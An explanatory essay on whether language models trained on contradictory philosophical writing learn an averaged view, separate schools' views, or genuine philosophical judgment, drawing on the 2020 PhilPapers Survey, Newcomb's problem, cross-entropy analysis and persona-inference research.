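# Whether language models inherit philosophical judgment by imitating the written corpus

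## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train them on an enormous body of human writing, which includes philosophy in the form of Plato's dialogues, journal articles, encyclopedia entries and forum arguments. The writers contradict one another on most of the large questions, and nobody has ever been in a position to mark their answers right or wrong. It is unclear what a model learns from this material. It might learn some average of the writers' opinions, or how to reproduce the views of any one school on request. It might also acquire some of the ability that the better writers used in their work.

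Philosophical judgment is the ability to tell better philosophical arguments and positions from worse ones, including on questions that nobody has discussed before. Strong chess players disagree about openings, much as philosophers disagree about arguments, but every chess game they record ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and philosophical debates have no comparable result.

### Prediction, imitation and outcome signals

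Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Suppose a document contains the words "In Newcomb's problem, a rational agent takes". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, perhaps 40% to "both" and 35% to "one". The document continues with "both", so the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make "both" slightly more probable. Another document, by an author who disagrees, continues with "one", so the program adjusts the parameters to make "one" slightly more probable. The program makes both adjustments without any information about which author is right.

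This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its answers, or automatically reward it on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that must pass a test. Most people only use models that have been through post-training, so an opinion in a chatbot's answer could come from either stage.

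Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, or learning to act by copying recorded expert behaviour, with no score for how well the behaviour worked. A chess program that learns to predict grandmasters' moves from old games is imitating. If a program instead plays its own games and learns from the results, it has an outcome signal. An outcome signal is information that shows, independent of anyone's opinion, whether an answer was right or a move worked. A philosopher's grade on an essay is not an outcome signal, however expert the philosopher, because the grade is an opinion. A field is feedback-rich if outcome signals are frequent and reliable, and feedback-poor if they are rare or absent.

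The line between imitation and feedback is a little blurred in practice. Writing about fields with plenty of feedback records some outcomes. Chess records give the result, and mathematicians withdraw proofs that fail, so a model that only predicts such text is still exposed to evidence of what worked. Philosophical writing offers rebuttals and hostile reviews instead, which are more opinions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, has warned for several years that AI could be worse at philosophy than at other subjects, because training needs either massive amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and Dai thinks philosophy lacks both.

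### How far philosophers disagree

The best measure of the disagreement is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. Everyone received the same 40 of the survey's 100 questions, plus at least ten of the other 60. The percentages below are the share of respondents who accept or lean toward an answer, excluding those who skipped the question or did not know the topic well enough to answer.

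| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of right action is correct? | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% |
| One box or two in Newcomb's problem? | Two boxes 39.0%, one box 31.2%, other 30.2% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No 41.9%, yes 38.4% |
| Is time travel metaphysically possible? | Yes 42.3%, no 41.0% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 51.9%, no 32.1% |
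| Does God exist? | No 66.9%, yes 18.9% |
| Is there an external world that people can know? | Yes 79.5% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 81.7%, no 13.1% |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | No 82.4%, yes 3.4% |

In the ethics row, consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and constraints that hold even when breaking them would do more good, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. A further 18.2% gave some other answer. The total is well above 100% because respondents could endorse several theories. Among all respondents to the question, 25.0% endorsed virtue ethics alone, 21.4% consequentialism alone and 19.7% deontology alone, so no theory comes near a majority. Philosophers do approach consensus on other questions and reach it on some. For example, 95.1% accept that adult humans are conscious.

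The disagreement does not seem to shrink with time. Philosophers answered 30 of the same questions in a 2009 survey, and among those who answered both times, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points in eleven years.

Two other findings matter for what a model could learn. The word "school" is useful for a group of authors who tend to give similar answers to many questions, such as consequentialists or physicalists (who hold that the mind is physical), but the answers are less closely correlated than the word implies. Belief in God is among the most informative single answers in the survey, yet it explains only 3.5% of the variation in the others. Ten well-chosen answers together explain 11.9%. So knowing that an author is a physicalist reveals rather little about the author's views on ethics or time. The respondents are also a narrow group, of whom 1,430 placed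 themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking departments. A model's training text includes writing by Aquinas, Hegel and many undergraduates, so there is no reason to expect the average view in that text to match the survey's.

### Newcomb's problem

According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the physicist William Newcomb invented this puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969.

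An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this and can't now change what the boxes hold.

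| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one box runs through expected utility, the average of an act's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whatever the agent chooses, and measure utility in dollars:

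- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

The predictor does not have to be anything like that good. One-boxing comes out ahead as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The argument for taking both boxes rests on dominance, the principle that if one option is better in every possible state of the world, a rational agent takes it. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so it pays $1,000 more either way.

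Dominance reasoning can mislead, as in the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also wasted if he is going to fail, so he should not study. He is plainly wrong, because studying raises the chance of passing. Two-boxers have to explain why they are not making the same mistake. They answer that studying causes passing, whereas taking a second box does not cause the other to be empty, because the prediction has already been made.

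The dispute is therefore over which probabilities belong in the calculation, since the arithmetic is correct either way. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of a state given the act, so choosing one box counts as strong evidence that it contains the million. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, so it uses the same probability, q, that the million is already in the box for both choices. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q.

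Nozick found that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", each half thinking the other silly. The split depends on who is asked. Readers of Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* favoured one box by 5 to 2, as Slate recounts. Among 48 decision theorists, by contrast, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown of the survey.

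One-boxers mostly leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, but this doesn't settle which choice is rational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that he never had a choice about the million, because the box was already empty when he chose. The predictor had set aside riches for irrational people only. Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must at least grant that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded, with regret, that they need not. Suppose the predictor instead promises the million to anyone who makes the choice that evidential theory condemns. The promise gives that choice the higher evidential expected utility, so evidential theory now recommends it, which contradicts the supposition. "So it's a standoff," Lewis wrote. Repeating the experiment and counting the winnings would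 not move either side, because they disagree about whether winnings measure the rationality of the choice.

The same structure appears in less exotic settings, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two isolated people does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the two are psychological twins who reason identically, each one's cooperation is evidence of the other's without causing it. Decision theorists recognise this as a version of Newcomb's problem, but someone who has only memorised "take both boxes" might well not.

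### What philosophers can check

Newcomb's problem is an extreme case of a general pattern. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, describes the pattern in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) by contrasting philosophy with long-range forecasting. Nobody can grade a prediction about 2040 today, but people can grade the same forecaster's predictions about next month and learn something from that. Philosophy, and ethics in particular, has no such indirect test. Philosophers can observe where opinion settles, but Carlsmith points out that this doesn't establish whether that opinion is correct. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), by Wei Dai, compares philosophy with mathematics, where a proof ends the debate, perhaps after another round or two of people looking for flaws. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough.

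Feedback does exist on a smaller scale. A logician can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, and a critic can show that two of an author's claims contradict each other. Philosophers also test theories on cases. Many of them long took knowledge to be justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples. In a similar case, a woman reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to show the right hour. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet most people hesitate to say that she knows the time.

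A counterexample like this provides real information quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the whole position is right. In the 2020 survey, 23.6% of respondents still accepted or leaned toward the justified-true-belief analysis, while 32.2% preferred another analysis and 30.6% thought that knowledge has none. The reason is that philosophers, as Carlsmith explains their method, give intuitions about cases substantial but limited weight, and adjust these intuitions and their principles to each other until the whole seems to fit. A theorist may always keep the principle and give up the intuition. Consequentialists do this when they accept that one ought to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. In the survey, 22.0% would push him and 56.0% would not.

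So philosophy gets some feedback, though not much, and it also draws on abilities from fields that get more. Carlsmith lists logic, mathematics, and the calibration of good forecasters among the abilities philosophy uses. A model could in principle learn these where results can be checked and then apply them to questions where they can't.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), is fairly hopeful that AI can learn philosophical judgment from people. People know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age, and a machine can plausibly mimic whatever lets them know such things. Judges can also recognise philosophy that is better than they could write, which would make their ratings useful even for work above their own level. The argument depends on there being human philosophical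 knowledge to mimic. Most philosophers believe there is, with 56.2% in the survey answering "a lot" and another 32.5% "a little", but they disagree about what it consists of. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that one-third is the right answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about how confident a person should be, on waking, that a coin landed heads. Only 27.7% of respondents to that question gave the same answer.

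### Three hypotheses about what a model inherits

The **averaged position** hypothesis is that a model ends up with one blended, majority or hedged view. "Average" can mean several things here, and Newcomb's problem shows how they differ.

An average could be a mean credence, a degree of confidence that reflects how authors split. If the survey stood in for the corpus, and each respondent who picked a side were certain of it, the mean credence in two-boxing would be about 56%. An average could also be the majority view, in which case the model would recommend two boxes without reflecting the 31.2% who chose one. The majority view depends on the population, however. A model would take one box if it absorbed the majority view of Gardner's readers, but two if it absorbed that of decision theorists. Finally, an average could be the tone of a survey article, which reports that both answers have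 able defenders and recommends neither. That tone is compatible with any credence, so writing this way does not show that a model holds an average opinion.

The **distribution over schools** hypothesis is that a model learns each school's views separately and produces whichever fit the context. Researchers use the term persona for a speaker or author whom a model represents in this way, with typical views and habits. The **latent skill** hypothesis is that a model acquires the reasoning ability behind the texts and can use it to reach conclusions beyond any author's.

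When asked for its own view, a model with an averaged position should give much the same answer however the question is phrased. A model with a distribution over schools should change its answer with the context, one-boxing after a page of evidential decision theory and two-boxing after a page of Lewis. Under the latent skill hypothesis, the answer should change in response to a better argument but not a rewording of the question, and it may well be a minority answer. Agreement between models does not distinguish these possibilities very well. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models were unanimous on 53 of 119 positions, which could reflect a shared average, a shared default persona or shared reasoning.

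Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At zero, the model always gives that output, so a model that assigns 56% probability to "two boxes" and 44% to "one box" would answer "two boxes" every time and look the same as a convinced two-boxer.

A user could ask the same model to write as a Kantian, a follower of Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. If the model has only an averaged position, it should use Kantian vocabulary but reach middle-of-the-road conclusions. If it has a distribution over schools, it should reach the conclusions that Kantians really reach, including the unpopular ones, at least on topics where Kantians have published plenty. If it has latent skill, it should work out what Kantian principles imply for a case that no Kantian has discussed, and perhaps identify where those principles give no answer.

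The most telling request is to assess a new argument. If a model has learned an averaged position, it can judge only the conclusion, so it should rate a bad argument for a popular view highly. If it has learned a distribution over schools, it will raise the stock objections of whichever school the context has called up, and these may or may not fit the argument. Only if it has learned a latent skill would we expect it to find the actual flaw regardless of where the argument leads. To test this, we could build on the example of the student who decided not to study. We could give a model several arguments from dominance on unfamiliar subjects, some where the act influences the outcome and some where it does not, and see whether its verdicts depend on that difference or on how agreeable the conclusions sound.

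More than one of the hypotheses can be true of the same model. Pretraining might produce a distribution over schools, from which post-training selects a single cautious persona that sounds like an average, while some reasoning skill operates inside every persona. The skill could also be partial. A model might reliably spot invalid steps but be unable to weigh one whole position against another. People doing philosophy also get feedback on the first task but little on the second. Even a complete skill would not guarantee agreement. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. If so, two models could both reason superbly about Newcomb's problem and still choose differently.

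## What next-word prediction learns from authors who disagree

Pretraining scores a language model on its predictions, and that score does not reward a middle position. A model trained on people who disagree therefore need not end up somewhere between them.

For each word of a document, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and charges the negative logarithm of that probability. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.61. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average charge. This average is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

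L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[−log p̂(x)]

Here p is the distribution the training texts come from, p̂ is the model's distribution over texts, and E<sub>x∼p</sub> is the average over texts x drawn from p. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the loss for a text is the sum of the losses for its words.

### Why the best prediction matches the split

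Suppose 100 authors have answered the same question, 60 with A and 40 with B. The model is given the question but no information about who is answering, and it assigns probability x to A and 1 − x to B. Its average loss is −0.6 ln x − 0.4 ln(1 − x).

| Probability the model gives to A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |
| 1.00 | infinite |

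The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −0.6/x + 0.4/(1 − x) = 0, so x = 0.6. If the model were certain of the majority answer, its loss would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to the answer the 40 dissenters gave.

The same holds for any number of answers. If q is the true distribution of what comes next and p is the model's prediction, the loss equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). The first term, the entropy of q, measures how unpredictable the authors are, and no model can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q and is zero only if the two are identical. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Under a proper score, as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) puts it, "honesty is the best policy". *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model reaches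 the minimum only by matching the true probability of every next word given the words before it, which means it also matches the probability of every whole document.

If 60% of the texts on a question answer A and 40% answer B, the best possible predictor gives 60% of its probability to texts that answer A, in the words that A's supporters use, and 40% to texts that answer B. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the optimum for data from several experts as the average of the experts' probability distributions. This average doesn't blend their opinions, just as every essay in a mixed stack of Kantian and utilitarian essays is still either Kantian or utilitarian. The predictor will produce hedged text too, but only as often as human authors hedge in that context.

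### When imitation does blend the experts

Some imitators do average the experts they copy. Robots often learn by predicting an expert's action as a number, such as a steering angle, and training minimises the squared difference between the robot's number and the expert's. Suppose 100 drivers steer around a tree, 60 to the left (−1) and 40 to the right (+1). The robot's prediction a then minimises 0.6(a + 1)² + 0.4(a − 1)², which gives a = −0.2. This is the mean of the drivers' actions, and it steers the robot almost straight into the tree.

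*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind, in which a robot arm had to push an object around an obstacle to a target. Half of its 100 training demonstrations passed the obstacle on the left and half on the right. The squared-error imitator blended the two, pushed straight ahead and failed in all 20 trials. The researchers' own method, which chooses actions by how near the goal they lead, succeeded in 95%. Squared-error imitation doesn't always produce a blend, however. Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network may settle on one of the experts' options instead of the mean.

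The robot blends actions because it has to output a single action, not because its error is squared. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) traces the squared-error method to an assumption that expert actions cluster around a single value in a bell curve. Without that assumption, squared error can be harmless. The Brier score takes squared differences over the whole list of probabilities, and Shao and colleagues show that it has the same optimum as the logarithmic score, so it would also lead a model to 60/40. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so it can represent a disagreement without resolving it.

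### Two sources of an apparent average

A model that has learned the 60/40 split perfectly can still look as though it holds a single opinion. One reason is temperature, a setting that changes how text is sampled from the model but not what the model has learned. To generate text at temperature T, a program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1, the model answers A 60% of the time. At 0.5, it answers A about 69% of the time, since 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36/0.52, and at zero it always answers A. Zhang and colleagues compare low temperature to a majority vote among the experts, which can be an improvement when there are right answers.

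The other reason is missing context. Suppose the question follows a passage that is five times likelier to come from a B author than from an A author. It need not contain any argument about the question, and might only cite the journals that B authors read. Bayes' rule then gives

P(B | passage) = (0.4 × 5) / (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1) = 2/2.6 ≈ 77%

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
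|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | A 60%, B 40% | A 69%, B 31% | always A |
| Question after the passage | A 23%, B 77% | A 8%, B 92% | always B |

A second, independent passage of the same strength would raise B to 94% at temperature 1. So this model's "majority view" is what it predicts when the prompt contains no information about the author. A person who was 60% confident in A would respond quite differently. A good argument in a page of B's prose might change that person's mind, but a list of B's favourite journals should not.

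Philosophers can express the same position in many ways, so it matters whether real models match the split among authors in meaning as well as in wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this on trivia and mathematics questions in more than 650 experiments. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

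They explain this by noting that a poorly calibrated model could easily lower its loss. If it were right on only 60% of the questions where it had 70% confidence, for example, it could shift some probability away from its top answer on all of them. Training should find such a simple adjustment, provided the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how often it would give each answer. Calibration was often much worse after post-training with reinforcement learning or similar methods, which do not use a proper scoring rule. It also broke down on mathematics when base models reasoned step by step, since a model cannot predict at the start which answer its reasoning will reach.

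Unlike those questions, philosophical questions have no answer key, but the same explanation applies. A model lowers its loss by matching the text that follows a question. In trivia that text is usually the correct answer, while in philosophy it is whatever view the author held. A well-calibrated base model's 56% confidence in two-boxing would therefore estimate how often authors in that context choose two boxes, not how likely two-boxing is to be rational.

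### Inferring who is writing

The calculation with the passage treats the author's identity as a hidden variable, which a predictor has to infer from the text so far. An early theory of this kind is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), by Xie, Liang and colleagues. They wanted to explain why GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it continued with "Polish", though nobody had trained it to learn from examples. On their account, each training document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, that shapes all of its sentences. A good predictor has to work out the concept, and its prediction is then an average over concepts:

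p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on one concept. If we replace "concept" with "author type" and allow two types, the formula gives the 77% above. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference works for a simplified kind of text, assuming that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the right concept is distinct enough from the others.

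Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the idea to authors who disagree. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them, without labelling them by author. Although the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, most of the articles the trained network produced were coherent. Of all the articles it produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average value for A-type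 articles, the network produced A-type articles 89% of the time.

This is a small example of a distribution over schools of thought. Andreas concluded that we shouldn't expect such a model to have beliefs of its own, since beliefs belong only to the authors it is modelling at the time. The model also has to infer beliefs that an author has not yet mentioned. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", for example, it has to estimate what else a person with that rare opinion would think.

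The more strongly authors' beliefs are correlated, the more a model can infer about an author from any one of them. Andreas's authors were perfectly predictable once their type was known, but philosophers' answers in the 2020 survey were only weakly correlated. After a page defending physicalism, a good predictor should therefore change its estimate of the author's view on Newcomb's problem only slightly. A model that assigned every physicalist the same opinions would predict badly.

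*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the inference inside large models. It treats a persona as the hidden variable and the persona's first-person statements as the evidence. The researchers computed a typical internal state for each of three personas, then tracked how closely the model's state resembled each one as statements accumulated in the prompt. By the end, the weight on the correct persona averaged 0.96, where 1 would be a complete match. This does not establish that the model follows Bayes' rule, because the probability it assigned to each persona at the start is unknown.

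*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the theory to chatbots. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a chatbot's opinion on Newcomb's problem is the Assistant's opinion, and the model may still be able to simulate the other authors it learned from. In its summary, Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals that don't belong to any persona, and whether the account will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

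### Predicting an author and judging an argument

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea, arguing that a good enough predictor models the world that produced the text, including its authors, and that a prompt supplies evidence about that world. But the only evidence a prompt can supply is that certain words were written. If a user types "The following argument is sound", an ideal predictor predicts what comes next in documents where somebody wrote that sentence, and many of those documents go on to present a bad argument.

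Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a post-trained version of GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, which is a fair guess at what such a document would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, the model produced a report that claimed to present a full solution. The second text looked more like a serious attempt, but they point out that it was only a prediction of an article claiming to solve the problem, and they could not tell whether it was the best solution the model could give. A prompt such as "A decisive refutation of consequentialism" has the same weakness.

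This matters for the latent skill hypothesis because prediction can reward a model for not using a skill it has. A model that can detect the flaw in an argument should point it out when predicting a careful critic, but continue as if nothing were wrong when predicting the argument's author. Andreas describes an early test on questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. Models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so some of the errors came from the kind of author the model was imitating rather than from a lack of knowledge.

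It is less clear when prediction would teach a model to detect the flaw. Often the model doesn't need to, because surface cues predict the next words as well as an understanding of the argument would. A model that has seen hundreds of summaries of Gettier's cases can finish the next one without representing why the belief falls short of knowledge. "One might object that" is a safe continuation in nearly any paper, and the author's school often makes the conclusion predictable long before the argument reaches it.

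Cues such as an author's school and prose style fail when the next words also depend on the quality of the argument. Kalai and colleagues give a grammatical parallel. A model that uses only the last two words cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time on a mixture of such sentences about men and women. To do better, it has to use a word much further back. Similarly, if a referee's report on a new argument begins "The argument fails at step", the next word is a number. Finding the mistake helps to predict that number, while the referee's school and prose style hardly help.

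We can estimate how strongly training rewards a model for detecting whether arguments are valid. Suppose critics give verdicts on new arguments, half of them valid and half invalid, and the critics are right 90% of the time. A model that ignores validity can do no better than assign each verdict a 50% chance, for a loss of 0.693 per verdict. A model that detects validity perfectly can lower the loss to 0.325, a reduction of 0.368. If the critics are right only 60% of the time, detecting validity lowers the loss only to 0.673, a reduction of 0.020, or about an eighteenth as much. If they simply approve of conclusions they like, detecting validity doesn't lower the loss at all, and the model does better to learn their preferences. So prediction can teach a model to judge arguments, but only to the extent that the writers used that skill and their writing reflects it.

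A model's own probabilities can't reliably show which side of a philosophical debate is right. In their analysis of factual errors, Kalai and colleagues use a base model as a classifier that counts a text as valid if its probability is above some threshold. They show that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. But they assume that the training text contains no errors, so high probability indicates truth to the extent that the model has learned the training text well. That assumption doesn't hold for a corpus that includes both sides of a philosophical debate. Fluent defences of one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would both pass the threshold. Training on contradictory texts can sometimes favour the correct answer, though Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that it mostly fails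 to filter out a false rule that is applied consistently.

### What the optimum leaves open

So far this section has described a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect. Kalai and colleagues observe that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, and a finite model has to use its capacity where it lowers the loss most. The averaged position hypothesis could therefore still hold in some cases. For example, a model might learn the overall 60/40 split but ignore a passage that points to a B author. It would then give B 40% when the right figure is 77%, which adds about 0.28 nats to its expected loss each time such a passage occurs. In a famous debate, this happens often enough to matter. In an obscure one, the total added loss may be so small that training never corrects the error, and the model gives the same blend of answers whoever is supposed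 to be writing.

Models make further errors when they generate text, because they have to continue from their own earlier words, mistakes included, whereas in pretraining they always predict the next word of a real document. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how these errors accumulate, and cites earlier findings that as models generate more text, their output becomes less predictable than their training loss implies. A model writing a long essay as a Kantian could therefore drift away from Kantian conclusions, even if it would predict each sentence of a real Kantian's essay quite well.

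Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in what they can do. Xie and colleagues trained models of several sizes on artificial text and found that the larger ones learned better from examples in a prompt, even though their pretraining loss was the same.

Cross-entropy constrains a model least on new questions, because it is an average over texts that occur, and a situation that never occurs contributes nothing to it. Suppose no author has ever discussed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box after the agent chooses, according to what the agent did. A causal decision theorist should now take one box, because the choice brings about the contents. One model, writing as Lewis, might work this out, while another might respond to the familiar boxes, predictor and name by recommending two boxes as usual. If the two models make the same predictions on every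 text that does occur, they have the same loss, and both can be optimal. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that knowing only that a model learned by prediction does not rule out any behaviour outside the training distribution. Training methods presumably favour some ways of generalising over others, but the cross-entropy optimum does not determine which.

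## Whether philosophical texts record the skill that produced them

A model can learn a skill from text only if the skill leaves some trace there. Published philosophy mostly contains the arguments that authors kept, and much less about those they threw away or how they came to see that one objection mattered more than another. Dai thinks these gaps make philosophical reasoning very hard to learn by imitation. Carlsmith, Bentham's Bulldog and some others expect sufficiently capable models to acquire it anyway.

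### Dai's three parts of philosophical reasoning

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints an answer and stops, this machine can change what it has already printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is correct, but nobody watching it can tell whether the current output is final. Similarly, someone following philosophy in 1950 might have thought that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief was final, but Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963.

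Dai sees two problems with training a program to imitate such a machine from everything it has printed. The machine may have internal state that engineers can't observe, which would make it very hard or impossible to copy. And a copy that has matched every output so far might still settle on different answers later, which the engineers can't rule out unless they understand how the machine works.

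Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments, evaluate existing ones, and update a hidden state that changes how they propose and evaluate from then on. For instance, a philosopher who takes Gettier's cases seriously may start checking every definition she reads for cases that meet it only by luck, without ever writing down that she does so.

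Evaluation seems the easiest of these to learn, because philosophers publish so many verdicts on each other's arguments. One could train a model to evaluate arguments, then have a computer search for the ones the model rates highest. Dai grants that this might work but sees no grounds for confidence in it. One danger is that the search will also find bad arguments that the model overrates. Suppose one candidate argument in 100,000 is a real breakthrough, and the model gives its top rating to every breakthrough but also to one bad argument in 1,000. A search through 100,000 candidates will then turn up about one breakthrough and 100 bad arguments.

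Dai argues that there is too little training data for a model to learn the first activity, proposing. For example, a large corpus contains many retellings of Gettier's counterexamples, which teach a model to retell them, but only one instance of Gettier thinking of them.

The shortage is less severe if people use the same ability outside philosophy. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis says the core of philosophical reasoning is finding new sets of concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. On this view, the people who turned natural philosophy into physics used this ability, as do researchers now looking for the right units in which to describe neural networks. Their work would add a good deal of material from outside philosophy. But Ruthenis also holds that such discoveries can often be credited to a select few, whereas many researchers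 tend to make more routine discoveries at about the same time. If so, examples of people finding such concepts are rare in every field.

### Inferring what authors did not write down

Dai thinks a model can't learn the third activity, updating the hidden state, because the state is unobservable. That reason isn't enough, since predictors often infer things they can't observe, as Andreas's small network did with its authors' types. A philosopher's hidden state should also affect what she writes next, so her writing gives a predictor evidence about that state.

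Inferring a change in a philosopher's outlook from her papers can take a lot of text. Suppose the odds are even that her outlook has changed, and each paper she writes favours the correct hypothesis by a factor of only 1.2. It takes 17 papers to bring the odds above 20 to 1, since 1.2<sup>17</sup> ≈ 22. If her outlook shifts every few papers, it will shift again before the predictor has that much evidence. The predictor could do better by learning from thousands of authors how outlooks typically shift, provided philosophers are similar enough in this respect. Some philosophers also leave a fuller record of changing their minds in letters, drafts and forum threads.

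A model can also match the text perfectly without representing the reasoning that produced it. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) examines models that mix several strategies for solving the same kind of problem. The researchers wanted to add a hidden variable to represent the strategy. Standard training methods could leave this variable unused, because a model that ignores it already fits the distribution of answers as well as possible. A different training objective, which gives more weight to words where the original model is uncertain, did recover the strategies on a controlled set of algorithmic tasks. The researchers could check that result against reference strategies, but nobody has a list of the strategies that philosophers really use.

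Some researchers have tried to add the missing reasoning back into texts. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a document as the compressed result of a longer thought process and train a model on reconstructions of that process. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to go through mathematical web pages a few sentences at a time and write out the background knowledge and reasoning steps behind each passage. For example, where one page stated without much explanation that data must be centred before a certain statistical analysis, GPT-4o-mini explained what goes wrong if the data are not centred.

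They then continued pretraining a small, 1.1-billion-parameter model on the pages and thoughts together, and compared it with models trained on the same number of tokens (8 billion) of different text. They evaluated the models on two standard tests, MATH, which has competition problems, and GSM8K, which has simpler word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
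| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the pages with reasoning written in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages, each passage paired with its reconstructed thought | 25.4% | 33.6% |
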